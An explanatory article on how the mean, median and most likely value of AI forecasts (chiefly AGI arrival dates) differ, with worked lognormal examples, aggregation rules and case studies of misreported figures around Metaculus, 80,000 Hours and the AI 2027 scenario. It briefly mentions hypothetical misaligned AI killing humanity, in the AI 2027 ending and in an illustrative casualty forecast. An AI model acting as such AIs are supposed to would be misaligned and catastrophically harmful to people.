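# Comparing AI estimates when one is a mean and the other a median: common misreadings and how to avoid them

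## What the mean, the median and the most likely value each say

AI forecasters usually summarize the range of values they consider possible with one number, such as a year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, here AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks), a probability of human extinction, or a count of lives saved per dollar. The most common summaries are the mean, the median and the mode, which is the most likely value. For adult height, the three are nearly equal, so it matters little which one is reported. For many quantities in AI forecasting they differ widely, so forecasters who report different ones can publish different years despite holding the same beliefs, or the same year despite disagreeing badly.

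*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a 2026 note on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the writing on AI risk, describes first reading "two years" as a mean, then concludes that most speakers intend a median, the time by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold define their timelines that way, as do the research group Epoch AI and the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran among published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A reader of the note commented that they usually think in terms of the mode, the most likely value, and that this makes timelines look shorter. How much shorter depends on the shape of the speaker's probability distribution.

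### One distribution, three numbers

A distribution assigns a probability to each range of values an uncertain quantity could take. A percentile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. If the 10th percentile of someone's AGI forecast is 2029, that person sees a 10% chance of AGI before 2029. The median is the 50th percentile, so the quantity is equally likely to fall below or above it. The mean, also called the expected value, is the average of all possible values, weighted by probability. The mode, or most likely value, is where the distribution peaks.

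The mean and the median can also be calculated for a plain list of answers. If five people answer 2, 3, 5, 10 and 40 years, the median is 5, the middle answer, and the mean is 12, the sum divided by the number of answers. If the last answer were 400 instead of 40, the median would still be 5, but the mean would be 84.

The mean, the median and the most likely value are equal in a symmetric distribution with a single peak. In a skewed distribution, which has a longer tail on one side, they differ, and the mean lies further towards the long tail. Distributions of AGI arrival times tend to be skewed because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could take decades or centuries.

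A standard curve for quantities like this is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve. Two numbers fix it: the median, and a spread that statisticians write as σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the logarithm. Suppose a forecaster's years until AGI follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 and a σ of 1. There are then about two chances in three that the true figure lies within a factor of 2.7 of the median, between 3.7 and 27 years. The other two statistics follow from short formulas:

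- mode = median × exp(−σ²) = 10 × 0.368 = 3.7 years
- mean = median × exp(σ²/2) = 10 × 1.649 = 16.5 years

| Statistic | Years from December 2026 | Date | Chance that AGI has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 3.7 | 2030 | 16% |
| Median | 10 | 2036 | 50% |
| Mean | 16.5 | 2043 | 69% |

So one forecaster, with one set of beliefs, can truthfully publish 2030, 2036 or 2043.

In this distribution, AGI in under 5 years is exactly as likely as AGI in over 20, because 5 is half the median and 20 is twice it. But 20 is ten years above the median and 5 is only five years below, so the late cases raise the mean above the median. The most likely value is below the median because the probability is more concentrated in the earlier years. AGI has a 26% chance of arriving between years 5 and 10 and the same chance between years 10 and 20, but the first period is half as long, so each year in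 it is more likely on average.

The gap between the mean and the mode grows quickly with uncertainty. The mean is exp(1.5σ²) times the mode, or 1.5 times when σ is 0.5, 4.5 times when σ is 1, and 29 times when σ is 1.5. In the two-year timeline example, with σ still at 1, the median is 5.4 years if the speaker meant the mode and 1.2 years if the speaker meant the mean. If two people say "two years" but one means the mode and the other the mean, a listener who concludes that they agree has missed a more than fourfold difference between their medians.

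A σ of 1 gives an 80% interval (the 10th to the 90th percentile) of 2.8 to 36 years, which is not especially wide compared with published forecasts. *Broad Timelines* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. It also describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. That forecast has its peak in 2028 and its median in 2030, with only a 27% chance of arrival by the peak. Real forecasts are not exactly lognormal, and the numbers here are a worked example, not a prediction, but the mode, median and mean fall in the same order in most forecasts with a long late tail.

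The mode depends on the length of the time intervals used. In the worked example, the most likely single year has a probability of about 6.5%, so AGI very probably does not arrive in that year. The most likely five-year stretch runs from roughly year 2 to year 7, with its middle at about 4.5 years rather than 3.7. The statistics handbook of the US standards agency NIST shows the same effect. NIST drew 10,000 random numbers from a lognormal distribution and found a mean of 1.677 and a median of 0.989, close to what the formulas give for a median of 1 and a σ of 1. The formula for the mode then gives 0.37, but NIST reports 0.680 because it took the midpoint of the tallest bar in a histogram, and wide bars blur a sharp peak.

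### When AGI may never come

The worked example so far assumes that AGI arrives eventually. Many forecasters give some probability to it never arriving, because a catastrophe might come first or governments might ban it permanently. Their forecasts then have no finite mean arrival date.

Suppose the forecaster gives a 10% chance to "never" and spreads the other 90% over the same lognormal curve. Computing a mean requires assigning a number of years to "never". The 90% contributes 14.8 years to the mean. If "never" counts as 100 years, the mean is 24.8 years. If it counts as 1,000 years, the mean is 114.8, and at 10,000 years it is 1,014.8. The mean grows without limit as the assigned number rises, so it is infinite, or undefined if "never" is not treated as a number of years. The same is true for any chance of "never" above zero, even one in a million, so a forecaster who is not entirely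 certain that AGI will come has no finite mean arrival date to publish.

A forecast still has a median date if the chance of "never" is below 50%, because the median depends only on order. "Never" counts as later than every date, and how much later makes no difference. With a 10% chance of never, the median is the date by which the lognormal part has reached 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%, which is 11.5 years away instead of 10. With a 40% chance, the median is 26 years away. Once the chance reaches 50%, there is no median date, because there is no longer any date by which arrival is as likely as not. The forecaster can still publish a 10th or 25th percentile, or the probability of arrival by some fixed year.

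The LessWrong note describes a way to keep the mean usable when AGI might never arrive, which is to average only over the cases in which it does. In the worked example, this conditional mean is 16.5 years whether the chance of never is zero, 10% or 40%, because the calculation leaves that chance out. The number can therefore mislead when published alone. Two people may both report a conditional mean of 16.5 years when one is sure that AGI is coming and the other sees a 40% chance that it never will. The first gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by December 2036, and the second gives it 30%. The note advises naming the statistic and mentioning any serious probability of never alongside it, which adds perhaps ten words.

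The same caution applies to a conditional median. Forecasters often say "if it happens at all, my median is 2036", and listeners tend to forget the condition.

### One person's uncertainty and the spread between people

The discussion so far has assumed one forecaster, but most published figures combine estimates from many. Producing such a figure involves choosing a statistic twice, once to summarize each person's uncertainty and once to combine the results across people. The word "median" or "average" in a headline often refers to only one of these choices.

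Three forecasters are enough to show the trouble. Give each a lognormal distribution with a σ of 1, and let their medians be 5, 10 and 60 years. Someone who wants a single figure for the group could report any of these:

| What the publisher computes | Result |
|---|---|
| The median of the three medians | 10 years |
| The median of the averaged distribution | 13 years |
| The median of the three means | 16.5 years |
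| The mean of the three medians | 25 years |
| The mean of the three means | 41 years |

The top and bottom rows use the same three people's forecasts. The 13-year figure comes from a pooled forecast, which combines several people's forecasts into one using a rule that has to be stated. Here, the pooled chance of arrival by each future date is the plain average of the three people's chances, and the 13-year figure is when that average reaches 50%. Including the forecaster with the 60-year median makes this figure later, but by much less than it raises the mean of the medians.

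Organisations combine individual forecasts in different ways. Metaculus bases its community prediction on the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. For the 2023 ESPAI survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, and averaged the curves. The year at which the averaged curve reaches 50% is therefore the median of an averaged distribution. It is wrong to call that year "the median expert's forecast", and "the average forecast" is too vague.

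Pooling also hides how much the experts disagree. A pooled curve that reaches 50% only after decades could come from a hundred experts who are all equally unsure, or from fifty who expect AGI next year and fifty who expect it next century. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports separate ranges for the uncertainty in the pooled forecast and the disagreement among experts. The experts disagreed widely about automation by 2048, with the middle half of their probabilities ranging from 1% to 60%.

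A person's probability for a yes-or-no event, such as human extinction, is already a mean. If extinction counts as 1 and survival as 0, a 10% risk is an expected value of 0.1. Someone who gives equal weight to a model with a 1% risk and one with a 19% risk should therefore say 10%. The median outcome is 0 for any risk below 50%, so it isn't useful. So when a newspaper reports a "median extinction risk" from a survey, the figure must be the median of the respondents' probabilities.

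The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, lists three kinds of date for its forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026): the most likely (modal) year, the median arrival date, and the date its model produces when every input is set to its median. The third date comes from a median-parameter run and need not equal the median of the model's outputs.

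### What each number is best at

Why would anyone prefer one of these statistics to another? Statisticians answer by asking how much it costs to be wrong.

If the penalty for a wrong forecast is the absolute error, the number of years by which it misses, the best forecast is the median. In the worked example, moving a guess from 8 years to 9 reduces the error by a year if AGI arrives after year 9 and increases it by a year if AGI arrives before year 8. More than half of the probability still lies on the late side, so the move reduces the expected error. Moving the guess later continues to reduce the expected error until the guess reaches the median, where equal probability lies on both sides.

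Now suppose the penalty is the square of the error, so that a miss of 20 years counts four times as much as a miss of 10. For a guess x, the expected penalty is the variance of the distribution plus (mean − x)². The variance doesn't depend on x, so the best guess is the mean. It is later than the median because squaring gives large misses extra weight, and the largest possible misses are very late arrivals.

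In the worked example the figures come out like this:

| Published guess | Expected absolute error (years) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Mode, 3.7 years | 13.2 | 631 |
| Median, 10 years | 11.3 | 509 |
| Mean, 16.5 years | 12.6 | 467 |

Each statistic does only slightly better than the other two under its own penalty for error. Even the best single guess misses by more than eleven years on average, which is a fair argument for publishing a range instead.

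A forecaster who correctly reports the mean can score worse than one with no skill if forecasts are judged by absolute error, which favors the median. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One imaginary forecaster, the "statistician", knew the process that generated the prices and always gave the true mean. Another, the "pessimist", knew nothing and gave 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The price distribution was so skewed that its median was less than half its mean, so absolute error penalized the statistician for reporting the mean. When Gneiting added a forecaster who gave the median, that forecaster had an absolute error of 0.86, lower than both.

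Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast must either name the statistic or announce the penalty for errors in advance. Econometricians still use this framework, for instance in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026). Citing the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, Gneiting notes that without a named statistic or penalty, some people will report a mean, others a median or a mode, and others a percentile that suits their own fear of erring in one direction. The question "When do you think we'll get AGI?" includes neither.

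A forecasting tournament can set payments that reward honest medians or means but not, in general, honest modes. The mode is roughly the best answer when a forecaster gets full credit for landing very close to the truth and nothing otherwise, as in an office sweepstake on the year. But the best answer changes with how close a forecast must be to earn credit, as the five-year stretch showed. Gneiting did not know whether any penalty existed under which the exact mode is always the best report. Heinrich proved in 2014 that none does, at least when the forecaster's distribution can be any distribution with a density. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching, 2021) takes up the narrower case of distributions with a single peak.

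### Totals, bets and deadlines

Many people who use AI forecasts need to add estimates together, which works with means but generally not with medians. Suppose ten independent projects each have a 30% chance of saving 100 lives and otherwise save none. The median for each project is zero, so the medians add up to zero, even though the programme saves 300 lives on average. Adding the ten means of 30 gives the correct total. This is why charity evaluators report expected lives saved per dollar.

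The error can be large with real forecasts. In 2022 Metaculus asked its users how many people would catch monkeypox that year, and displayed a median of about 248,000 infections. To find how much monkeypox to expect, *Metaculus and medians* calculates the mean of the same distribution as about 1.73 million, about seven times the median. The users had put a 10% chance on almost 5 million infections or more, and the median would be the same however many infections those worst cases involved. In a reply to a comment, its author gives a more extreme example, a forecast with a 40% chance that unaligned AI kills everyone and a 60% chance that it kills one person. The median is one death, while the mean is more than 3 billion. Averaging on a logarithmic scale, as forecasters often do with quantities that span many orders of magnitude, gives about 9,200 deaths, an outcome that has no probability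 in the forecast.

The monkeypox mean has a problem too, because it depends heavily on the tail of the distribution. The figure of 1.73 million excludes everything past the 95th percentile. When the author extended the sum to the 99th percentile, the mean rose to 4.7 million, with nearly two thirds of the total coming from the top 5% of the distribution. The author suspects most users had hardly thought about that region. NIST's handbook gives an extreme example, a sample from the Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric with very heavy tails. The sample's values ran from about −29,000 to 89,000 around a centre of zero. The mean of such a sample is useless however much data one collects, while the median stays close to the centre.

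The mean and the median also set the fair terms of different bets. If a contract pays a dollar for every year before AGI arrives, its fair price in dollars is the mean number of years, which is 16.5 in the version of the worked example where AGI is certain to arrive eventually. If two people bet a dollar each, at even odds, on whether AGI will arrive before a certain date, the fair date is the median. Both calculations average the possible payoffs, but the even-odds bet pays the same however long after the date AGI arrives, so the long tail doesn't affect the fair date.

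People mostly use dates to tell when they should be ready, or when something becomes more likely than not to have happened. A small chance of arrival in 2300 affects neither answer. In the discussion under *Metaculus and medians*, a commenter called an expected date for AI silly, and the author agreed that the median matters a lot more than the mean for arrival times, whether of AGI or of a food delivery.

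Even the median is the wrong date for many plans. Suppose an organisation must finish some safety work before AGI arrives, and each year of finishing too late is nine times as bad as each year of finishing too early. Under Gneiting's framework, the best deadline is the 10th percentile of the forecast. In the worked example, that falls in autumn 2029, about a year before the mode and seven years before the median.

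## Finding out which statistic a published figure is

Publishers of AI forecasts often don't say which statistic a figure is, and sometimes they name the wrong one. A reader can usually work out the right one by answering five questions in order.

1. What quantity is it: a date, a probability or a value per dollar? The units settle that much, but the exact event takes more care. Metaculus runs one question on "weakly general" AI and another on general AI. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus listed September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. The definition is normally in the resolution criteria or the wording of the survey question. Without one, nobody can safely compare the figure with another.

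2. Which statistic summarizes each person's or model's uncertainty? For a date, look for an attached probability: "50% by 2033" is a median and "25% by 2029" is a 25th percentile, whatever the author calls them. The probability of a yes-or-no event is already an expected value. A value per dollar is usually a mean, which the methods section should confirm. If a date has no probability attached, read it once as a median and once as a most likely year. For a lognormal forecast with a σ of 1, the two readings put the forecaster's median a factor of 2.7 apart. If a conclusion holds under both, the missing label does no harm.

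3. Which statistic combines the people? Survey papers explain this in the methods section, usually under "aggregation", and forecasting platforms explain it in their help pages. The rule can be an odd one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, fitted a gamma curve, which has a shape and a scale, to each respondent's three answers. It then took the median shape and the median scale separately and built the group's curve from those. Suppose three respondents have shapes of 1, 2 and 8 and scales of 10, 40 and 5 years. Their own medians are 7, 67 and 38 years, but the group's curve has a median of 17. If the publisher gives no rule, call the figure "a pooled forecast, rule not stated", and don't attribute it to a typical expert.

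4. What is it conditional on, and when did people make it? Conditions tend to sit in titles and footnotes, after words like "if", "given" or "after". Metaculus users put the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence at 28 months, which assumes that weakly general AI arrives at all. For an arrival date, find out how the publisher treated "never". If there is no answer, quote the figure with that gap stated, and don't build a mean on it.

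5. Is it raw model output or the author's overall view? Look for a phrase like "all things considered", or a passage in which the author adjusts the model's result. The date from a median-parameter run, for example, need not be the date its author believes. When the text leaves this open, attribute the figure to the model and not to the person.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus uses different rules for yes-or-no questions and for dates. For yes-or-no questions, its *Scores FAQ* describes the community prediction as "a time-weighted median of all forecasters". In Metaculus' example, three forecasters are at 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. The mean would be 53%.

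Metaculus weights recent forecasts heavily. It keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 1,900 standing forecasts, the newest 60 or so carry half the total weight. A few dozen new or updated forecasts can therefore move the headline figure a long way, even when most forecasters haven't changed theirs.

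On date questions each user submits a whole distribution, so there is more to combine. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, whose team included several Metaculus staff, give the formula:

f(x) = π₁f₁(x) + π₂f₂(x) + … + π_M f_M(x)

Here f₁ to f_M are the users' distributions and the weights π add up to 1. McAndrew and colleagues weighted everyone equally in their study, but note that the weights can depend on recency and past accuracy. The formula averages the distributions first, and the headline date is the median of the averaged distribution. *Metaculus and medians* also takes the headline number from an aggregate distribution.

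Readers could easily take Metaculus' general description, a "median of user forecasts weighted by recency", to mean that the date is the middle user's. In the earlier example of three forecasters, the aggregate date and the middle forecaster's date were three years apart.

### Five groups in one table

The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours compares five groups of forecasters in a widely quoted review. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* lists the year by which each group gives AGI a 25% chance. Two of the groups are superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political events. Using one percentile throughout was a good decision, because it answers the second question for every row at once. The third and fourth questions have different answers from row to row:

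| Group | Year of 25% chance | Rule for combining people | Event, and date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | 2026 | None given | AGI, undefined; January 2025 |
| Published AI researchers | about 2032 | Average of fitted curves | AI better than humans at all tasks; 2023 |
| Metaculus users | 2027 | Average of curves, newest weighted most | Four-part test, including robotics; January 2025 |
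| Superforecasters in the XPT survey | 2047 | Median across 33 people | Same four-part test; 2022 |
| Samotsvety superforecasters | about 2029 | None given | Same four-part test; 2023 |

The company leaders' row is the weakest. 80,000 Hours reports that the leaders say AGI will arrive in 2 to 5 years, and its table lists this as a 25% chance by 2026 without explaining the conversion. Some such statements give no probability to convert. In a 2023 podcast, quoted by a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI able to pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation "could happen in two or three years". That might mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance.

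The Metaculus row is out of date. 80,000 Hours updated its text in February 2026 to give a 25% chance by 2029, but left 2027 in the table.

On the fifth question, the review gives its overall view in words: experts think AGI before 2030 is "a realistic possibility", and many think it will take much longer. Citing a Metaculus date from the review as 80,000 Hours' own forecast is a misreading.

### The "mean estimate" that was a median

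In the caption to its chart of Metaculus forecasts, 80,000 Hours says that the "mean estimate" for AGI fell over four years from 50 years to five. Further down the same page, it calls the 50-year figure a median.

The five-year figure is also a median. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2030, just over five years away. The quartiles were October 2026 and April 2038, and 1.7% of the probability was on dates after 2199.

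The lowest mean those figures allow is 7.7 years. It comes from placing all the probability as early as possible: a quarter immediately, a quarter in October 2026, a quarter in April 2030, 23.3% in April 2038 and the last 1.7% at the end of 2199. Spreading the probability evenly between the quartiles and using a lognormal tail from 2038 to 2199 gives a mean of about 16 years. Even this estimate counts "after 2199 or never" as 2199. Metaculus collects only the total probability beyond a question's range, not how it is distributed there, so nobody can calculate the full mean from its data.

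The wrong label barely affects the review's main claim, because the forecasts did shorten and comparing one median with another is fair. But it would mislead a reader who takes "mean" literally and tries to work out the median. A lognormal distribution with a mean of five years and a σ of 1 has a median of three years, so this reader would think Metaculus users gave even odds of AGI by early 2028, two years earlier than their actual median. For comparison, that median moved by nearly two years in about two months, from January 2032 in December 2024 to April 2030 in February 2025.

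80,000 Hours also writes that Metaculus forecasters "average" a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. That wording is correct because Metaculus takes a weighted average of its users' probability curves, which gives 50% for 2033.

Later texts have repeated the mistake. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, quotes the "mean estimate" sentence directly below a table with a column headed "Metaculus Median". The same table gives November 2027 as the Metaculus median for 2026, but a copy of the general-AI question that Longterm Wiki stored in February 2026 shows April 2033. November 2027 is much closer to Metaculus' date for weakly general AI, so the table probably gives the date for the wrong question. If so, confusing the two questions caused an error of more than five years, well over twice the error from reading "mean" literally.

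### When the median hides the worst outcome

A correctly labelled median can still be the wrong number to use. *Metaculus and medians* gives an extreme example in which unaligned AI has a 40% chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills one person. The median is one death, and it would still be one if the chance of extinction were 1% or 49%, but just past 50% it would become the whole population. Asking the first question in the checklist is enough to avoid this mistake. The quantity is a number of deaths, and someone deciding how much to spend on preventing them needs the mean, or at least the probability of the worst case.

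Metaculus users give a median forecast of 8.79 billion for the human population five years after AGI. On a separate question, they give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct by then. If that chance rose to 20% and nothing else changed, the median population would fall by only about 0.2 billion, while the mean would fall by about 1.7 billion.

*Metaculus and medians* suggests printing means beside medians on questions that use a logarithmic scale. It also gives the best argument against this, which is that a few users who enter absurdly high numbers, as a joke or by mistake, could multiply the mean several times. One user's forecast of monkeypox infections had a middle range of 743,000 to 15 million, which implied a mean of nearly twice the upper figure. The user had probably never considered that mean.

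McAndrew and colleagues found evidence for that suspicion in 1,275 forecasts about the same outbreak, by then renamed mpox. Curves that looked reasonable on the logarithmic scale had long upper tails when converted to ordinary numbers, and the researchers suspect that many forecasters did not intend them. A mean calculated from such curves depends partly on the design of the input form. It is safer to look for a direct forecast of the catastrophe, such as the 1% for extinction, than to calculate a mean from a distribution whose tail the forecasters may not have intended.

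### Signs of a wrong or missing label

"Average" is the least reliable word because it may refer to the mean of one distribution, an average of several people's probabilities, or loosely any middle figure. Readers can tell which only by checking the method, as the two phrases in the 80,000 Hours review show.

In the sentence "Experts expect AGI by 2047", the word "expect" suggests an expected value, which is a mean, but the figure is nearly always a median. "Experts" suggests a shared view, but the figure may come from a curve that pools their forecasts and that few of them would endorse.

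Phrases such as "the forecast is" and "Metaculus predicts" usually introduce a date without its probability. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Metaculus "currently predicts" a weak human-like AI in January 2026. That date was a median, and about half of such dates should pass without the event. A reader who didn't know this might conclude that the forecast had failed, because in the second half of 2026 the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was September 2027. Metaculus' own list of questions also gives a date and a range without naming the statistics. The labels "median", "lower 25%" and "upper 75%" appear only on each question's page.

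An "expected" value, however, is sometimes literally a mean. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small market on the platform Manifold, copies the Metaculus question and its criteria. In April 2025 it displayed an "expected" value of early 2036, while the Metaculus median was then about 2030. Some of the six-year gap comes from the market's different and much smaller crowd, and some from the difference between a mean and a median.

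## Comparing forecast years: the most likely year against the median year

When a title gives a year without naming a statistic, readers assume one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which an AI company automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, by the end of that year. It ends either with misaligned AIs killing almost everyone in 2030 or with the company slowing down and people surviving. After its authors released a new model at the end of December 2025, the Independent and the business magazine Inc reported that the forecast had slipped from 2027 to 2034. But Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved his median for AGI by about two and a half years.

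### How 2027 went from a median to a mode

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024. His co-author Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the scenario's timeline roughly followed that median. In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028. The team kept the original timeline because shifting the events by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting.

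In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander says the team stayed with 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". Other members of the team, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

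The year on the cover stayed the same, but the statistic it represented changed from a median to a mode. A note added to the scenario's foreword in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project later collected Kokotajlo's past statements into one series:

| When Kokotajlo gave it | Median for AGI |
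|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 |
| February to April 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 |
| November 2025 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |

The first two rows are rough reconstructions from the probability Kokotajlo gave for human-level AI by 2040, and the third refers to a "point of no return" rather than to AGI. The later rows are more reliable. If "2028" means mid-2028, following the project's convention, the median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. This is a real change, and the newspapers reported its direction correctly.

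### Seven years or two and a half?

The AI Futures Project responded to the coverage in January 2026 with a correction that named five articles, in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror. The Post's headline was "The world has a few more years", and the Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left".

According to the correction, The Guardian, Inc and the Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Every outlet except Inc compared the old most likely year with a median-parameter run, which is the new model's output when each input is set to its median. Those four outlets presented the default dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the dates came from Lifland's inputs. The Post also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new medians.

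The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* shows how the mistake can happen even when a year is labelled correctly. The article accurately describes 2027 as the "most likely year" for AI to automate coding, but then compares it with "the 2030s" for coding and 2034 for superintelligence without naming the statistic for either. It also reports a delay of about three years, which doesn't fit its own figures, since the original scenario reached superintelligence in 2027, seven years before 2034. The article quotes Kokotajlo's remark that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", which is a reason not to use 2027 as the starting point.

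Inc's article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), was less accurate than the other outlets' coverage. It opens by saying that Kokotajlo predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, AI kills humanity in only one of the two endings, and that happens in 2030. The article then wrongly gives 2034 as Kokotajlo's new date for superintelligence. The correction lists this misattribution for the other four outlets but not for Inc.

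For a fair comparison, one also needs Kokotajlo's new mode. In the distribution that Toby Ord describes in *Broad Timelines*, the mode is 2028 and the median 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. By presidential term, the chances of AGI are 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. With those figures, the possible comparisons look like this:

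| What a reader compares | Earlier figure | Figure in January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode with Kokotajlo's mode, AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median with Kokotajlo's median, AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median with Lifland's median, AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's mode with Kokotajlo's median, AGI | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
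| The scenario's year with superintelligence in a run on Lifland's median inputs | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

Only the first three rows compare the same kind of estimate. Kokotajlo's median moved further than the mode, which changed little, because much of the added probability went to later years.

The bottom row changes the statistic, the person and the source of the figure (a model run instead of an overall view), and much of the error comes from changing the person. Lifland's AGI median was already three years later than Kokotajlo's in April 2025, so anyone who starts with Kokotajlo's date and ends with Lifland's mistakes an old disagreement between two colleagues for a change of mind.

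### One run on median inputs

The AI Futures Model turns inputs, such as how quickly AI's coding ability doubles, into dates. The forecaster is unsure of every input, so each has a distribution. One way to get a date is a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and then takes the median of the resulting dates. A quicker way is to run the model once with every input set to its median, which is called a median-parameter run.

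The two methods can give quite different answers. Suppose AGI requires two stages in succession, and each independently takes 1, 2 or 6 years with equal probability. Each stage has a median of 2 years, so the median-parameter run gives 4 years. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, and their median is 7, so the median-parameter run is three years too early.

The run's result can also be too late. If the two stages are alternative routes to AGI, and it arrives when the first one finishes, the run gives 2 years. The true median is 1 year, because at least one route takes a year in five of the nine cases.

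Lifland's January figures suggest that the gap was large. Lifland's personal median for AGI was January 2035, and Lifland put the model's date about a year and a half later, around mid-2036. Yet newspapers gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence, which cannot arrive before AGI. The most likely explanation is that the 2036 figure was a median over many simulations and the 2034 figure came from a single run, so nobody had forecast superintelligence before AGI.

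A smaller case can be checked by hand. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple model for the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The model has three inputs, and Kokotajlo's medians for them in August 2026 were:

- AI makes engineers 2 times as fast today.
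- The excess over 1 doubles every 5 months.
- An automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times.

The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall median for the same milestone was November 2027. A journalist who reported May 2028 as Kokotajlo's forecast would have been off by six months, even though the calculation used Kokotajlo's own inputs. The choice of statistic explains only part of that difference, because the overall forecast also draws on a fuller model and other kinds of evidence.

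### The forecasts shorten again

The longer timelines of January 2026 did not last. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures of AI progress were moving at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In that scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of that pace from April 2025 onward, the same advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

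Those dates show when the story would end if it continued at the measured pace, so they are neither modes nor medians. The measured pace also depends on which average is used. Across individual predictions, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%. At 84%, the story would end in mid-2028, about a year sooner. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought those figures less reliable than the 65%, which gives each category of prediction its own weight, but by July they had raised their estimate to about 75% because of new data.

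The quarterly updates that followed are much easier to compare. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) specified both the milestone and the statistic. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians moved earlier by about a year and a half, which would put Kokotajlo's in mid-2029.

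The August update added the 10th and 90th percentiles for an automated coder. Kokotajlo's 10th percentile was January 2027 and Lifland's was June 2027, only five months apart. Their medians were November 2027 and January 2030. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030 and October 2070, more than forty years apart. They largely agree about how soon it could happen but disagree about how long it might take if it doesn't happen soon.

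The sharp change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. From this they calculated a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

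Kokotajlo previously gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, which puts the median at about the end of 2028. If arrival in 2027 is now more likely than not, that median has moved earlier by at least a year in under three months. The authors also give AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so the median falls before 2028 at the top of that range and in 2028 or later at the bottom.

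The update made a stronger claim about 2027 than the original forecast did, although its full title, which ends with "Will Happen in 2027 After All", could easily suggest a return to that forecast. In April 2025, the most likely year was 2027, and Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028. In November 2026, all the authors thought a superhuman AI researcher was more likely than not to arrive during 2027.

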